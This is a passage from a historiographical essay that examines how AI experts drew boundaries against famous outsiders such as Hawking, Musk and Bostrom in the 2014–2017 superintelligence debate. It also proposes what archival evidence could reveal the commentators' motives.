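Galanos describes a boundary between AI experts and famous outsiders, but also helps to draw it by calling the commentators' knowledge "questionable" and then advising policymakers to give experts a larger role. This meets the strict conditions for boundary work, because it advises officials whom to listen to based on a quality that one group has and the other lacks. In *AI hype and experts*, a talk given in the same year, Galanos (2019) also described Bostrom's book as resting on "suspicious data in terms of expertise". If this referred to Müller and Bostrom's survey, the complaint has some merit, because the respondents were not typical of the field.

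A study that treats experts who agree with outsiders as the outsiders' allies will tend to find that the outsiders lacked expert support. Galanos's thesis defines AI specialists as people who do the technical work of coding and building systems, which includes Russell. But a chart in the thesis places Russell with Hawking, Bostrom and Kissinger in a group devoted to a "singularity narrative" that non-specialists had fuelled. Galanos describes the specialists in this group as using the narrative to obscure other challenges.

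Researchers can study this kind of public debate without starting from this distinction. In *Creating certainty where there is none*, Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025) analysed 31 texts about AI, most of them from the year after ChatGPT's release. They grouped computer scientists, investors, economists and journalists together as influential commentators, and sorted the texts by whether they were enthusiastic about AI, fearful of it, or critical of both attitudes. They relied on technical research to check the claims, but did not decide in advance whose claims needed checking.

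Galanos's recommendation can draw a boundary and still be right, since governments that regulate a technology should consult people who understand it. The thesis is more generous than the article's abstract. It says that Hawking, Musk and Tegmark were not completely ignorant of AI research, and that AI researchers such as Minsky had encouraged grand ideas about intelligent machines for decades before the three made their statements. It recommends judging would-be experts on their grasp of both the technical and the social sides of AI, and not on credentials alone, a standard that some practitioners would also fail.

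### What could show the motives

Galanos concedes that it is hard to interpret what people said about AI without knowing their vested interests. This difficulty affects every explanation in this section, because nearly all the evidence consists of public statements. A researcher who told a reporter that Hawking did not work in AI could have been worried about losing a grant, or could have cared only about the truth.

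Interviews can help, particularly when people admit something that discredits them. The specialists who said they exaggerated in grant applications are believable for that reason, and because Galanos kept them all anonymous. But these interviews covered definitions of AI, its promises and its funding, and all the interviewees were based in Britain. The interviews do not show why Brooks or Hassabis spoke as they did. If someone asked those two today, ten years of progress in AI would probably influence their answers.

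Letters and emails from the time would be more useful. Li's email is public only because someone leaked it. The press offices of Google, Facebook and Toyota may have told their researchers what to say about Musk in July 2017, and a written instruction would be strong evidence for the interests explanation. Messages between researchers about AI winters and grant committees would support the professional strain explanation. Evidence that the same people complained just as sharply in private about their own employers' exaggerations would favour the sincere correction explanation.

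A historian could do some of the work without private papers, by collecting everything that a fixed list of researchers said about superintelligence between 2014 and 2017, noting whether a reporter had asked, and comparing the dates with proposals for regulation and the amount of press coverage. Musk's speech would be a poor test because it combined an alarming warning with a call for regulation. Hawking's BBC interview in December 2014 would be a better one because it caused a great deal of alarm and, as the BBC reported it, included no call for regulation.
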